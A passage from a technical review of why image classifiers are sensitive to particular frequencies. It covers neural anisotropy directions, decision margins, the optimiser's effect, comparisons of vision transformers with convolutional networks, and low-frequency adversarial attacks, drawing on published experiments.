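x = εyv + w,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a fixed pattern of length 1, and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction except v. The sign of v·x therefore always gives the correct label. In the main experiment, the images have 32 × 32 grey pixels, ε is 1 and σ is 3, which makes the noise about 96 times as long as the signal. The researchers built one dataset for each wave in the Fourier basis, with that wave as v. They then trained LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks on 10,000 images from each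 dataset.

All the networks except LeNet fitted nearly all their training images, but they classified new images well only for some waves, and those waves differed between architectures. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, succeeded for every wave. It has too few weights to fit 10,000 labels from the noise alone, so it has to use v. A deep network can memorise the noise instead.

The networks can represent the right solution. Without noise, all of them except LeNet succeeded for every wave, and with enough training images ResNet-18 learned even the directions that were hardest for it. The networks fail because they tend to learn other solutions that fit the same data.

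Removing the pooling layers made accuracy roughly equal across frequencies. It also gave the networks more capacity, so the size of the original networks cannot explain why they overfitted.

### How pooling creates a preference

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe two mechanisms, both for linear pooling. Pooling by a factor S multiplies each frequency k by a number m(k) and then keeps every S-th value, which reduces D frequencies to M = D/S. By the folding rule, noise from S − 1 other frequencies lands on top of a signal at frequency ℓ. The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach from the pooled values is

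1 − Q(c·εγ(ℓ)/σ), with γ²(ℓ) = |m(ℓ)|² / Σⱼ |m(ℓ + jM)|²,

where j runs from 1 to S − 1, c is a constant, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

For example, averaging neighbouring pairs in a row of 32 pixels multiplies a wave of k cycles by cos(πk/32). Waves of 3 and 13 cycles, multiplied by 0.96 and 0.29, then fold onto each other. Dividing the signal's multiplier by the other wave's gives γ = 3.3 for a signal at 3 cycles and γ = 0.3 for a signal at 13 cycles, where stronger noise from 3 cycles covers the signal.

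This limit applies to pooling the raw image. In a network, convolutions before the pooling could remove the noise at 3 cycles and save the signal at 13. To show that a preference remains even then, the researchers analysed the model

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x),

where x is in Fourier coordinates, φ is the combined response of the convolutional layers, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, A does the folding, and θ is the final layer. Setting φ to 1/m(ℓ) at the signal's frequency and to zero elsewhere avoids all folded noise. This solution is equally accurate for every ℓ, but gradient descent does not find it equally fast.

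With a squared loss and noise in all directions, the average curvature of the loss with respect to φ(k) at initialisation is 2σ_θ²·m(k)²·σ², where σ_θ² is the variance of the initial final-layer weights. At the signal's frequency, ε² is added to σ². The learning rate has to be small enough for the most steeply curved direction, or the weights oscillate, so progress in flat directions is slow. The speed depends on

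ζ(ℓ) = ε²m(ℓ)² / (σ²·max m²).

Training is fast when ζ is much greater than 1 and slow when it is around 1 or lower. With ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, the averaging filter above gives ζ = 3.7 at 3 cycles and 0.34 at 13 cycles. The real networks also took much longer to train on some waves than on others, even with little noise.

### Finding the directions without training

Other patterns may describe a network's preferences better than waves do. Testing random patterns does not reveal them, because almost all random patterns gave the same accuracy, as each one mixes directions that are easy to learn with directions that are hard to learn.

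Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore define neural anisotropy directions (NADs): perpendicular input directions, ranked by how readily an architecture separates data along them. The method for finding them needs no training data:

1. Draw random weights, as at the start of training.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels of one fixed image.
3. Repeat with many sets of weights and average the products of the gradient with itself, C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].
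4. Take the eigenvectors of C, in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

When two images with opposite labels differ by v, a network's scores for them differ by about |v·∇f|. The average square of this difference over random networks is vᵀCv. By Markov's inequality, the share of random networks in which the square is at least η cannot exceed vᵀCv/η. For example, if vᵀCv is 0.01, at most 1% of random networks have a squared difference of 1 or more. When vᵀCv is small, few settings of the weights separate data along v, so such settings should be harder to find by training.

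For the linear pooling model, C is diagonal in Fourier coordinates, with entries proportional to m(k)². Its NADs are single waves, in the same order as in the curvature analysis. For logistic regression and for a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so these models have no preferred directions.

The NADs of practical networks are more complicated. In the Fourier domain, ResNet-18's NADs look like combs, with spikes at many frequencies, and DenseNet-121's are not ordered from low to high frequency. The paper does not explain these patterns. Folding may explain the combs, because waves that become identical after downsampling are evenly spaced in frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato had shown that the most sensitive directions of a linear strided layer can be mixtures of such waves.

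When the researchers repeated the synthetic test with NADs as v, accuracy fell steadily from the first NAD to the last. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the best of these networks on ImageNet, had the strongest preferences.

NADs give limited information about small attacks because of how they were computed. Exact gradients did not give meaningful results, so the researchers estimated gradients by changing each pixel by 100 in both directions, far more than typical pixel values. NADs therefore describe the coarse shape of the network's function, whereas small attacks depend on its local gradient.

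### Tests on CIFAR-10

To find out whether NADs matter for photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues planted a signal in the CIFAR-10 training images. They built a few directions from two neighbouring NADs and the three colour channels, then set each image's component along them to +0.05 or −0.05 depending on its class. A ResNet-18 could then classify the training images from the planted signal alone. Unlike in Ortega Caro and colleagues' hidden-signal tests, the test images did not contain the signal, so relying on it lowered accuracy.

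Test accuracy was very low when the signal was along the first NADs, but almost normal when it was along the last ones. The researchers suggest that the network learns features along the earliest NADs that separate the classes and does not use features along later ones.

The test images may account for part of this result because they still have their natural content along the planted directions. If the early NADs include low frequencies, that content is often much larger than 0.05, and it would greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that relied on those directions even a little. Natural content along late NADs may be too small to have the same effect.

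In another test, the researchers reversed the order of the NADs in every training and test image, so that content along the first NAD moved to the last and vice versa. This rotates the data without losing any information. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower.

Reversing frequencies instead of NADs does far less harm. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, swapped low and high DCT frequencies in every image and trained networks on the result:

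| Network and dataset | Original images | Frequencies reversed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 88.7% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.2% | 68.1% |

A strong built-in preference for low frequencies would have made the reversed CIFAR-10 much harder to learn than it was. The ImageNet gap is larger, but training on the reversed images stopped after 68 of 90 planned passes through the data. The large effect of reversing NADs therefore has little to do with whether frequencies are low or high. It may come from the comb-like patterns, or from scrambling the local structure that convolutions depend on.

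The NAD experiments show which features a network learns when several would fit the data. None of them measures how large a perturbation must be to fool the network. An attack depends on how the trained network uses those features, so a direction that is easy to learn isn't necessarily easy to attack.

### Margins follow the data

*Hold me tight!* measures the trained network's margin in different sets of directions. For a test image x and a set of allowed directions 𝒮, the margin is the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation within 𝒮 that changes the network's prediction. The paper estimates it with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. Each search is restricted to one block of DCT frequencies, and the blocks are equal in size and range from low to high frequency.

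On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were nearly the same at all frequencies. Different architectures trained on the same dataset showed similar patterns of margin across frequencies. The researchers conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help classify the training data, and that their outputs barely change along all others.

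They tested this by changing the data:

- Reversing the frequencies in MNIST and ImageNet also reversed the pattern of margins, though not exactly.
- Training on CIFAR-10 images with only the lowest quarter of the DCT coefficients made margins at high frequencies very large. DenseNet-121 still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly. A DenseNet-121 trained on the original images classified only 27.5% of the filtered ones.
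- Continuing to train an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on filtered images for a few passes had the same effect on its margins, so the network lost boundaries it had already learned.

The results of these changes to the data are good evidence that the data largely determine the margins. They don't rule out a contribution from the architecture, because the reversed margins were not an exact mirror image of the original ones. They also don't show whether the margins depend on how useful a frequency is or how strong it is, because low frequencies in photographs are both useful and strong, and reversing the spectrum moves both properties together.

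A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST images with the low frequencies removed still classified 98.7% of the filtered test digits correctly. High frequencies therefore help tell digits apart, yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST have large margins in high-frequency directions. This suggests that networks don't learn every useful feature, and that something else must determine which ones they learn.

### Where data and architecture meet

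Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, combine the two accounts. They track the matrix C from the NAD method during training, averaging it over random inputs as well as weights. For a wide fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer and high-dimensional inputs, they prove that C initially changes in proportion to S, the covariance matrix of the training images, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. For a wide linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and average pooling, C changes in proportion to CSC.

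Suppose the eigenvalues of C, which measure the architecture's preference, are 1 and 0.1 along two directions, and the images have variances of 1 and 10 along them. A fully connected network would change ten times as fast along the second direction. In the convolutional network, the rate is the variance times the square of the eigenvalue, which gives 1 · 1² = 1 and 10 · 0.1² = 0.1, so it would change ten times as fast along the first.

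Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that the CSC rule holds approximately for other networks, and that directions with very small eigenvalues in C hardly change throughout training. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, C became more similar to CSC early in training for LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (the last two without normalisation layers). In another test, the classes formed two concentric circles on a plane in a high-dimensional space. Fully connected networks learned to separate the circles on any plane, but ResNet-18 rarely did when the plane was chosen at random.

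This could explain the MNIST result, because high frequencies vary little between digit images and so contribute little to S. But S ignores the labels, so the early changes favour strong patterns whether or not they help with classification, whereas *Hold me tight!* studies trained networks. Movahedi and colleagues expect useful features to dominate later, but have not proved this. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) studies the same question for image generators, which still lack a general theory of preferred directions.

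### Margins and heat maps compared

For ImageNet, most of the apparent conflict between the large margins at high frequencies and the Fourier heat maps comes from a difference in frequency scale. The heat maps show that naturally trained networks are sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, but Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles per image. A DCT pattern with index k completes k/2 cycles, so 31 cycles corresponds to index 62 of 223. The margin measurements divide the whole range into 14 blocks, and the heat map covers only the first four. Both results are compatible with Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that ImageNet networks are sensitive to low and middle frequencies but fairly robust to the highest.

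On CIFAR-10, both methods cover the full spectrum. The margins are nearly uniform, but the heat maps show few errors at the lowest frequencies. This discrepancy may arise partly because the margin measurement combines neighbouring frequencies. The lowest block extends to 3.5 cycles, so it can include both insensitive and sensitive waves, and the attack can use the sensitive ones.

For a linear classifier, the margin within a block is |w·x| divided by the length of the part of w inside the block. A block with a single weight of 3 has the same margin as a block with eight weights of 1.06, because the two sets of weights have the same length. But a heat map would show one very sensitive wave in the first block and eight moderately sensitive ones in the second.

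The methods also use different perturbations. DeepFool chooses the best combination of frequencies, colours and signs for each image, while the heat-map method adds one prescribed wave of a fixed size. To resolve the remaining disagreement, researchers would need to make both measurements on the same networks, at the same frequencies and with perturbations of similar size.

Heat maps show that adversarial training reduces sensitivity to high frequencies. Consistent with this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, this happened even though the perturbations used in training had almost all their energy at low frequencies. Moving training images slightly in some directions can therefore make a network stop using features in quite different directions.

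### The optimiser's part

The optimiser can change a network's sensitivity even when the data and architecture stay the same. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp. Accuracy on unperturbed images was similar, but networks trained with SGD were more robust on all seven image datasets. The table shows accuracy on perturbed images for four of these datasets, averaged over Gaussian noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks.

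| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |

Ma and colleagues also divided the DCT coefficients into ten frequency bands of equal size and added random noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by a similar amount for every optimiser. At higher frequencies, networks trained with Adam and RMSProp often lost much more accuracy than those trained with SGD. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were especially vulnerable to noise in the upper-middle bands.

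Some frequencies hardly appear in the training images. If a frequency is entirely absent, plain gradient descent leaves a linear model's weight there unchanged, as noted earlier, but sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, can change it. For example, with three pixels, the gradient (3, 1, −1) has no component along the fastest DCT pattern, (1, −2, 1)/√6. Keeping only the signs gives (1, 1, −1), whose component along that pattern is −0.82. The update therefore adds weight at a frequency absent from both the data and the gradient. This does not reduce accuracy on clean images, but an attacker can use the added weight.

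In a three-pixel simulation, the loss under the worst ℓ2 perturbation was about 15% higher with sign gradient descent than with plain gradient descent. This agrees with the two-point example in the first section, where sign gradient descent gave smaller ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins. An earlier paper, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), showed that SGD finds a solution more robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks than adaptive methods do on a learning problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017 to study generalisation.

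It is unclear how much of the gap in deep networks comes from this mechanism. Ma and colleagues computed an upper limit on how strongly each network can amplify a perturbation, and the limit was lowest for SGD on every dataset. But on CIFAR-100 the limits were 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, a small difference compared with the ten-point gap in robust accuracy.

The experiments also left out weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights and would gradually remove those at frequencies absent from the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did use it, which may be one reason their networks became so insensitive to frequencies missing from the filtered images.

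Ma and colleagues call a frequency irrelevant if removing it from the training images hardly affects test accuracy. But the MNIST experiment with high frequencies shows that such frequencies can still contain enough information to identify the class, so "redundant" would be a better word for many of them.

### Simplicity and image frequency

Another explanation for what networks learn is simplicity bias, the tendency to fit data with simple functions. It differs from a preference for low image frequencies because a simple function can depend on high frequencies. A function proportional to the amount of a fine checkerboard in an image is linear, so it is as simple as one proportional to average brightness.

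A network can learn a large feature instead of a smaller, simpler one. In a synthetic test from *Hold me tight!*, a network could separate two classes with a straight boundary along one direction or with many alternating bands, spaced 10 units apart, along another. When the classes were less than 0.2 from the straight boundary, a fully connected network used the bands and made almost no use of the straight boundary. At a distance of about 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight boundary.

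A feature's direction also affects how much a network relies on it. Movahedi and colleagues gave networks a choice between a linear feature and a circular one. Networks with preferred directions relied on the linear feature when it lay along a preferred direction, but relied increasingly on the circular one as the linear feature moved to less preferred directions.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, re-examined simplicity bias in CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They took two images from different classes and gradually replaced one frequency band of the first with that of the second. The model's sensitivity to that band is the total change in its score divided by the distance between the two images in that band. They measured simplicity bias as the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to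 high ones. To vary the bias in ResNets, they replaced the ReLUs with a smoother function.

| Fine-tuned network | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-50, smoothest function | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101, ReLU | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101, smoothest function | 4.03 | 3.00 | 1.34 |

Smoothing the activation function mainly reduced sensitivity to high image frequencies. This is weak evidence about simplicity in general, because the measure defines simplicity as relative sensitivity to low frequencies. The two ReLU networks also fall on opposite sides of 1 on this measure, so even closely related convolutional networks can differ in which end of the spectrum affects them more.

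Chang and colleagues found that models with a stronger simplicity bias were more accurate on images from new sources and under attacks transferred from other models, but less robust to direct attacks such as PGD. These results therefore don't support the idea that making a network less sensitive to high frequencies protects it against an attacker with full access.

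## How vision transformers compare

Vision transformers classify images about as well as convolutional networks but use almost no convolutions. If small shared filters cause the preference for high frequencies that convolutional networks show on CIFAR-10, transformers should show less of it. They do on CIFAR-10, but the results on ImageNet are mixed.

### From patches to attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 photograph becomes a 14 × 14 grid. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a weight matrix to get a vector, the patch's embedding, and adds a code for the patch's position. Each attention layer then replaces a patch's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the patches. The weights depend on how well the patches' vectors match. Between attention layers, a small fully connected network processes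 each patch separately.

A vision transformer's patch embedding applies the same matrix to every patch, so it is a strided convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch width.

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so attention takes a weighted average of patches. If every patch gave half its weight to itself and a quarter to each neighbour in its row, attention would be the smoothing filter from the first section, applied to patches instead of pixels. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that stacked attention layers act like repeated low-pass filters. But this averaging only smooths out differences between patches. A wave that alternates between light and dark at every pixel looks the same in every 16-pixel patch, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Attention alone therefore doesn't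 make a transformer insensitive to fine patterns.

### Lower frequencies at equal accuracy

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, reaching test accuracies of 79.8%, 80.1% and 78.4%. For comparison, they stopped training a ResNet-18 near 80% accuracy, although it can reach 92%. They attacked all the networks with the same PGD attack they had used on convolutional networks, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

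All three transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's. A fully trained ResNet would probably have differed even more, since perturbations shift to higher frequencies during training, as noted earlier.

The researchers then gave each patch position its own embedding matrix, which removes weight sharing from the first layer. This moved the perturbations to still lower frequencies at every patch size. The comparison is fairest for 4-pixel patches, where the original and modified networks were almost equally accurate (80.1% and 80.2%). With 2-pixel and 8-pixel patches, the modified networks were about four percentage points less accurate, and the drop in accuracy could itself lower the frequencies. The result agrees with the locally connected controls described earlier, where weight sharing also mattered. The modified transformers still share weights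 across patches in their later layers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without any sharing.

The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer, with or without the shared embedding, and on every image for the ResNet. So the change in frequency did not protect the networks at this budget. Success rates this close to 100% can't show whether one network would withstand a slightly larger perturbation than another.

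### Filtering the perturbation

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested publicly available ImageNet networks. They ran 40 steps of PGD, took the DCT of the finished perturbation and kept either the low-frequency part (32 × 32 of the 224 × 224 coefficients) or the high-frequency part (192 × 192). The table shows accuracy at a pixel limit of 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

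| Network | Unperturbed | Low part | High part | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 75.7% | 60.3% | 44.0% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0% | 80.4% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S (convolutional) | 82.7% | 77.9% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 77.6% | 62.7% | 7.4% | 1.2% |

The plain transformer and the ResNet-50 each lost about 15 points to the low-frequency part. The transformer lost 32 points to the high-frequency part, while the ResNet lost 70. The transformer therefore differed mainly in being less sensitive to high frequencies. The high-frequency part still did more damage than the low-frequency part to all four networks, but it also contains 36 times as many coefficients.

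The second network in the table takes its patches from the output of a ResNet-50 instead of the raw image. Its accuracy under the high-frequency part of the perturbation was much lower than the plain transformer's, which suggests that early convolutional layers make a network more sensitive to high frequencies. At a limit of 0.01, no network in the table kept more than 1% accuracy under the whole perturbation.

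Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered the entire attacked image instead of just the perturbation. They kept only the frequencies within a circle around frequency zero, then widened the circle step by step, comparing accuracy on attacked and unattacked images at each width. They tested four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B). The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

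On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks' accuracy on attacked images first rose to about 40% as the circle widened and let in more detail, then fell to zero as it let in more of the perturbation. At low frequencies, these networks were about as accurate on attacked images as on unattacked ones. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images at those frequencies, and the gap grew quickly as the circle widened. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with three other attacks. They conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

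The gap may be absent at low frequencies simply because a network that can't classify heavily blurred images has little accuracy to lose to the perturbation. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all frequencies beyond a radius of 5 from CIFAR-10 images, a naturally trained ResNet-50 classified only 19% correctly, and 25% with a radius of 7. Transformers may have a larger gap partly because they recognise blurred images better.

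Image size may also matter. A CIFAR-10 image contains only four patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so researchers commonly enlarge these images to 224 × 224 for these transformers. Enlarging by a factor of seven leaves the original detail in the lowest seventh of the frequency range along each axis. If Chen and colleagues filtered the images after enlarging them, "low frequency" would mean something different for the two kinds of network.

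A second experiment avoided the blur by swapping frequencies between attacked and unattacked images. It confirmed that middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage to an ordinary ResNet-18. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, low and middle frequencies caused most of it, so adversarial training can shift a convolutional network towards the pattern that Chen and colleagues attribute to transformers.

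### Attacks on phase

Filtering a finished perturbation shows which parts of that perturbation do damage. It doesn't show how well an attack designed for those frequencies would do. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore attacked the Fourier coefficients directly. They wrote each coefficient as a magnitude M and a phase φ, and compared three attacks:

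- The magnitude attack multiplies each M by a factor.
- The phase attack adds an angle to each φ, which shifts the waves without changing their strength.
- The pixel attack adds a perturbation to the pixels, as usual.

Each attack minimises λ‖x′ − x‖₂ minus the classification loss, where x is the original image and x′ is the attacked image. A larger λ gives a smaller change. Results were compared at equal PSNR, the image quality measure introduced earlier.

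The pixel attack was the most effective against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack was the most effective against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were more vulnerable than ResNets to changes in phase and magnitude, and equally or less vulnerable to changes in pixels. The ordering changed above a PSNR of about 45 to 50 decibels, where the typical change per pixel is roughly one grey level out of 255.

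The phase attack mainly changed low frequencies in the transformers' images and high frequencies in ResNet-50's. The contrast is informative because the attack focused on high frequencies in ResNet-50's images even though it can make larger changes at low frequencies. Changing only the phase can alter a coefficient by at most twice its magnitude, and high-frequency coefficients in photographs are small.

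The ranking of the attacks is weaker evidence. The pixel attack can produce any image that the phase attack can, with the same distortion, so a perfect search would make it at least as strong. If the phase attack is stronger, the search over pixels must have missed a better perturbation. Kim and colleagues also found that, against ResNet-50, changing the phase of only the high frequencies worked better than changing the phase of all frequencies, which shouldn't happen with a perfect search either.

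The optimiser's settings may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.005, and Adam's first step changes nearly every pixel by about that amount, or 1.3 grey levels. This is a large step for an attack meant to change pixels by about one level. Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation. As the perturbation grew, the transformers' internal features moved in a nearly constant direction under the phase attack but changed direction sharply under the pixel attack. The steadier direction could make a good phase perturbation easier to find.

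They also combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, as in the mandrill and boat demonstration. ViT-B gave 34% of these images the label of the photograph that supplied the phases, compared with 2% for ResNet-50. Almost none got the label of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes. This suggests that the transformer relies more on phase, although it had also been pretrained on a larger dataset. Kim and colleagues also reduced all magnitudes by 90% and found that ViT-B still classified 86% of images correctly. This test is less useful because the change just makes the image darker by the same factor, so the result shows that ViT-B tolerates dim images.

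The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes convolutional networks as relatively stable under phase attacks. That overstates the difference, since the phase attack fooled every network on almost all images once it was strong enough.

### Using high frequencies and being disturbed by them

Other measurements on ImageNet do not fit the idea that transformers are mainly sensitive to low frequencies. In Krishnamachari and colleagues' gradient profiles, a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of ResNet-18 and of BiT, a large convolutional network, tapered off at high frequencies.

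*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports a similar contrast for DeepFool perturbations of 1,000 ImageNet images. The perturbations for ViT-B/16 were spread over almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 and BiT were concentrated at low frequencies. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result, but the two experiments used different attacks, image sizes and training data, any of which could explain the difference.

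Bai, Yuan and colleagues' results help explain part of the disagreement by showing that a network can make poor use of the information at a frequency and still be disturbed by noise there. Their study compared ViT-B with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images). ViT-B was more accurate than the ResNets on images containing only low frequencies and less accurate on images containing only high ones. Yet its Fourier heat map, which covers frequencies up to 31 cycles per image, showed high sensitivity to noise at the higher frequencies in that range.

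Training ViT-B on adversarially perturbed images for the first 200 of 300 passes through the data separated these two properties further. The model became better at classifying images from their high frequencies and less sensitive to single waves, especially high-frequency ones. Accuracy on normal images rose from 82.0% to 83.2%. Limiting the training perturbations to high frequencies gave almost the same gain, but limiting them to low frequencies gave none.

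### Recipe, data or patch size?

Transformers and convolutional networks usually differ in much more than their architecture. Shao and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy for the transformer ViT-S/16 and 13.2% for a ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, with the change to each pixel limited to 0.001. But each network had the training its designers had chosen, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

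In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared two more closely matched models, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size trained without extra data. They trained both models for 100 passes through ImageNet, and both reached about 77% accuracy. Under the same attack and limit, the transformer classified 22.1% of images correctly and the ResNet 17.8%, a gap of only about four points. At a limit of 4/255, neither classified any image correctly.

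Adversarial training widened the gap again, but replacing the ResNet's ReLU activations with GELU, a smooth alternative that transformers usually use, closed it. The table shows results at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Adversarially trained network | Unperturbed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

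Smoother activation functions also reduced high-frequency sensitivity in the CLIP experiments described in the previous section. Some of the apparent effect of attention could therefore come from the activation function. Bai, Mei and colleagues did not measure frequencies, so their experiment does not show whether it does.

The training method can matter as much as the architecture. In Shao and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ViT-B/16 had 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.001. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reached 59.8%. Shao and colleagues use the higher figure in their main comparison with convolutional networks, so part of the transformer's advantage there comes from training. Mondal and Jagtap attribute the 59.8% result to frequency-aware adversarial training, but this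 network had no adversarial training.

Training also affects frequency preferences. DeiT-S can be trained by distillation, which means it learns from a convolutional network as well as from the labels. Kim and colleagues found that the distilled version was particularly vulnerable to the pixel attack, like a ResNet, while the undistilled version was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like other transformers. In Bai, Yuan and colleagues' tests, distillation improved ViT-B mainly on high-frequency images. Of the data augmentation methods, CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another, helped most with low frequencies, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions, helped most with high ones.

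Extra training data is a less likely explanation for the difference in frequencies, because Kim and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated their comparison with networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection. Data can still change overall sensitivity. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* presents heat maps with a median error of 7.6% for a large transformer, 16.4% for BiT and 40.4% for ResNet-50. BiT is convolutional, but like the transformer it was pretrained on a larger dataset than ResNet-50. These figures may count changed predictions rather than true errors, because the transformer misclassified 17% of unperturbed images in another test in the same paper.

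Transformers and convolutional networks trained with the same recipe can still differ in robustness outside adversarial attacks. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that DeiT-S handled unfamiliar kinds of images much better than ResNet-50 when both used DeiT's 300-epoch training recipe. This suggests that architecture contributes to that kind of robustness, but it doesn't show which frequencies an attacker can exploit.

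Ortega Caro and colleagues found that smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations on CIFAR-10, just as smaller filters did in convolutional networks. It is unclear how this carries over to ImageNet. A 16-pixel patch is larger in pixels than any they tested, but it spans a fourteenth of the image's width, close to the sixteenth that a 2-pixel patch spans on CIFAR-10. Varying the patch size on ImageNet, with the training recipe and activation function held fixed, would show whether a patch's size in pixels or its share of the image's width matters.

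## Attacks confined to low frequencies

Many researchers used to think of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, say this belief arose because people hardly notice the perturbations and because early defences that blurred or compressed images had some success. An attack restricted to low frequencies tests this belief. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) built such attacks in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, but their aim was to fool a black-box network with fewer queries.

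### Keeping only the lowest coefficients

The DCT turns a colour channel of d × d pixels into a d × d grid of coefficients, with the lowest frequencies in the top-left corner. The attacker picks a ratio r and changes only the top-left block of rd × rd coefficients. To draw a random low-frequency perturbation, the attacker fills this block with random numbers, sets the rest of the grid to zero and applies the inverse DCT. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker takes the DCT of the pixel gradient and sets every coefficient outside the block to zero.

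A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With r = ¼, the block has 56 × 56 coefficients per channel, or 9,408 in total, which is 6.25% of the number of values in the image. The highest remaining frequency is 27.5 cycles across the image, compared with 111.5 for the full grid.

The restriction to low frequencies is exact under an ℓ2 limit but not under an ℓ∞ limit. Maiya and colleagues point out that the sign step of an ℓ∞ attack creates frequencies outside the chosen band. On four pixels, for example, the lowest-frequency DCT pattern after the constant one is proportional to (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92). Taking the signs gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which has about 15% of its energy at the highest frequency.

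### Narrower bands need larger perturbations

Guo and colleagues first tested the restriction on ImageNet with white-box access. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label rather than setting a fixed limit on its size. The table gives the energy of the perturbations relative to the unrestricted attack, and the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

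| Ratio r | Coefficients | Relative energy | Pixel change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 1 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 56% |

At r = 1/8, the attack used only frequencies up to 13.5 cycles across the image and still fooled the network every time, with changes of about two grey levels. Adversarial perturbations therefore don't have to be high-frequency.

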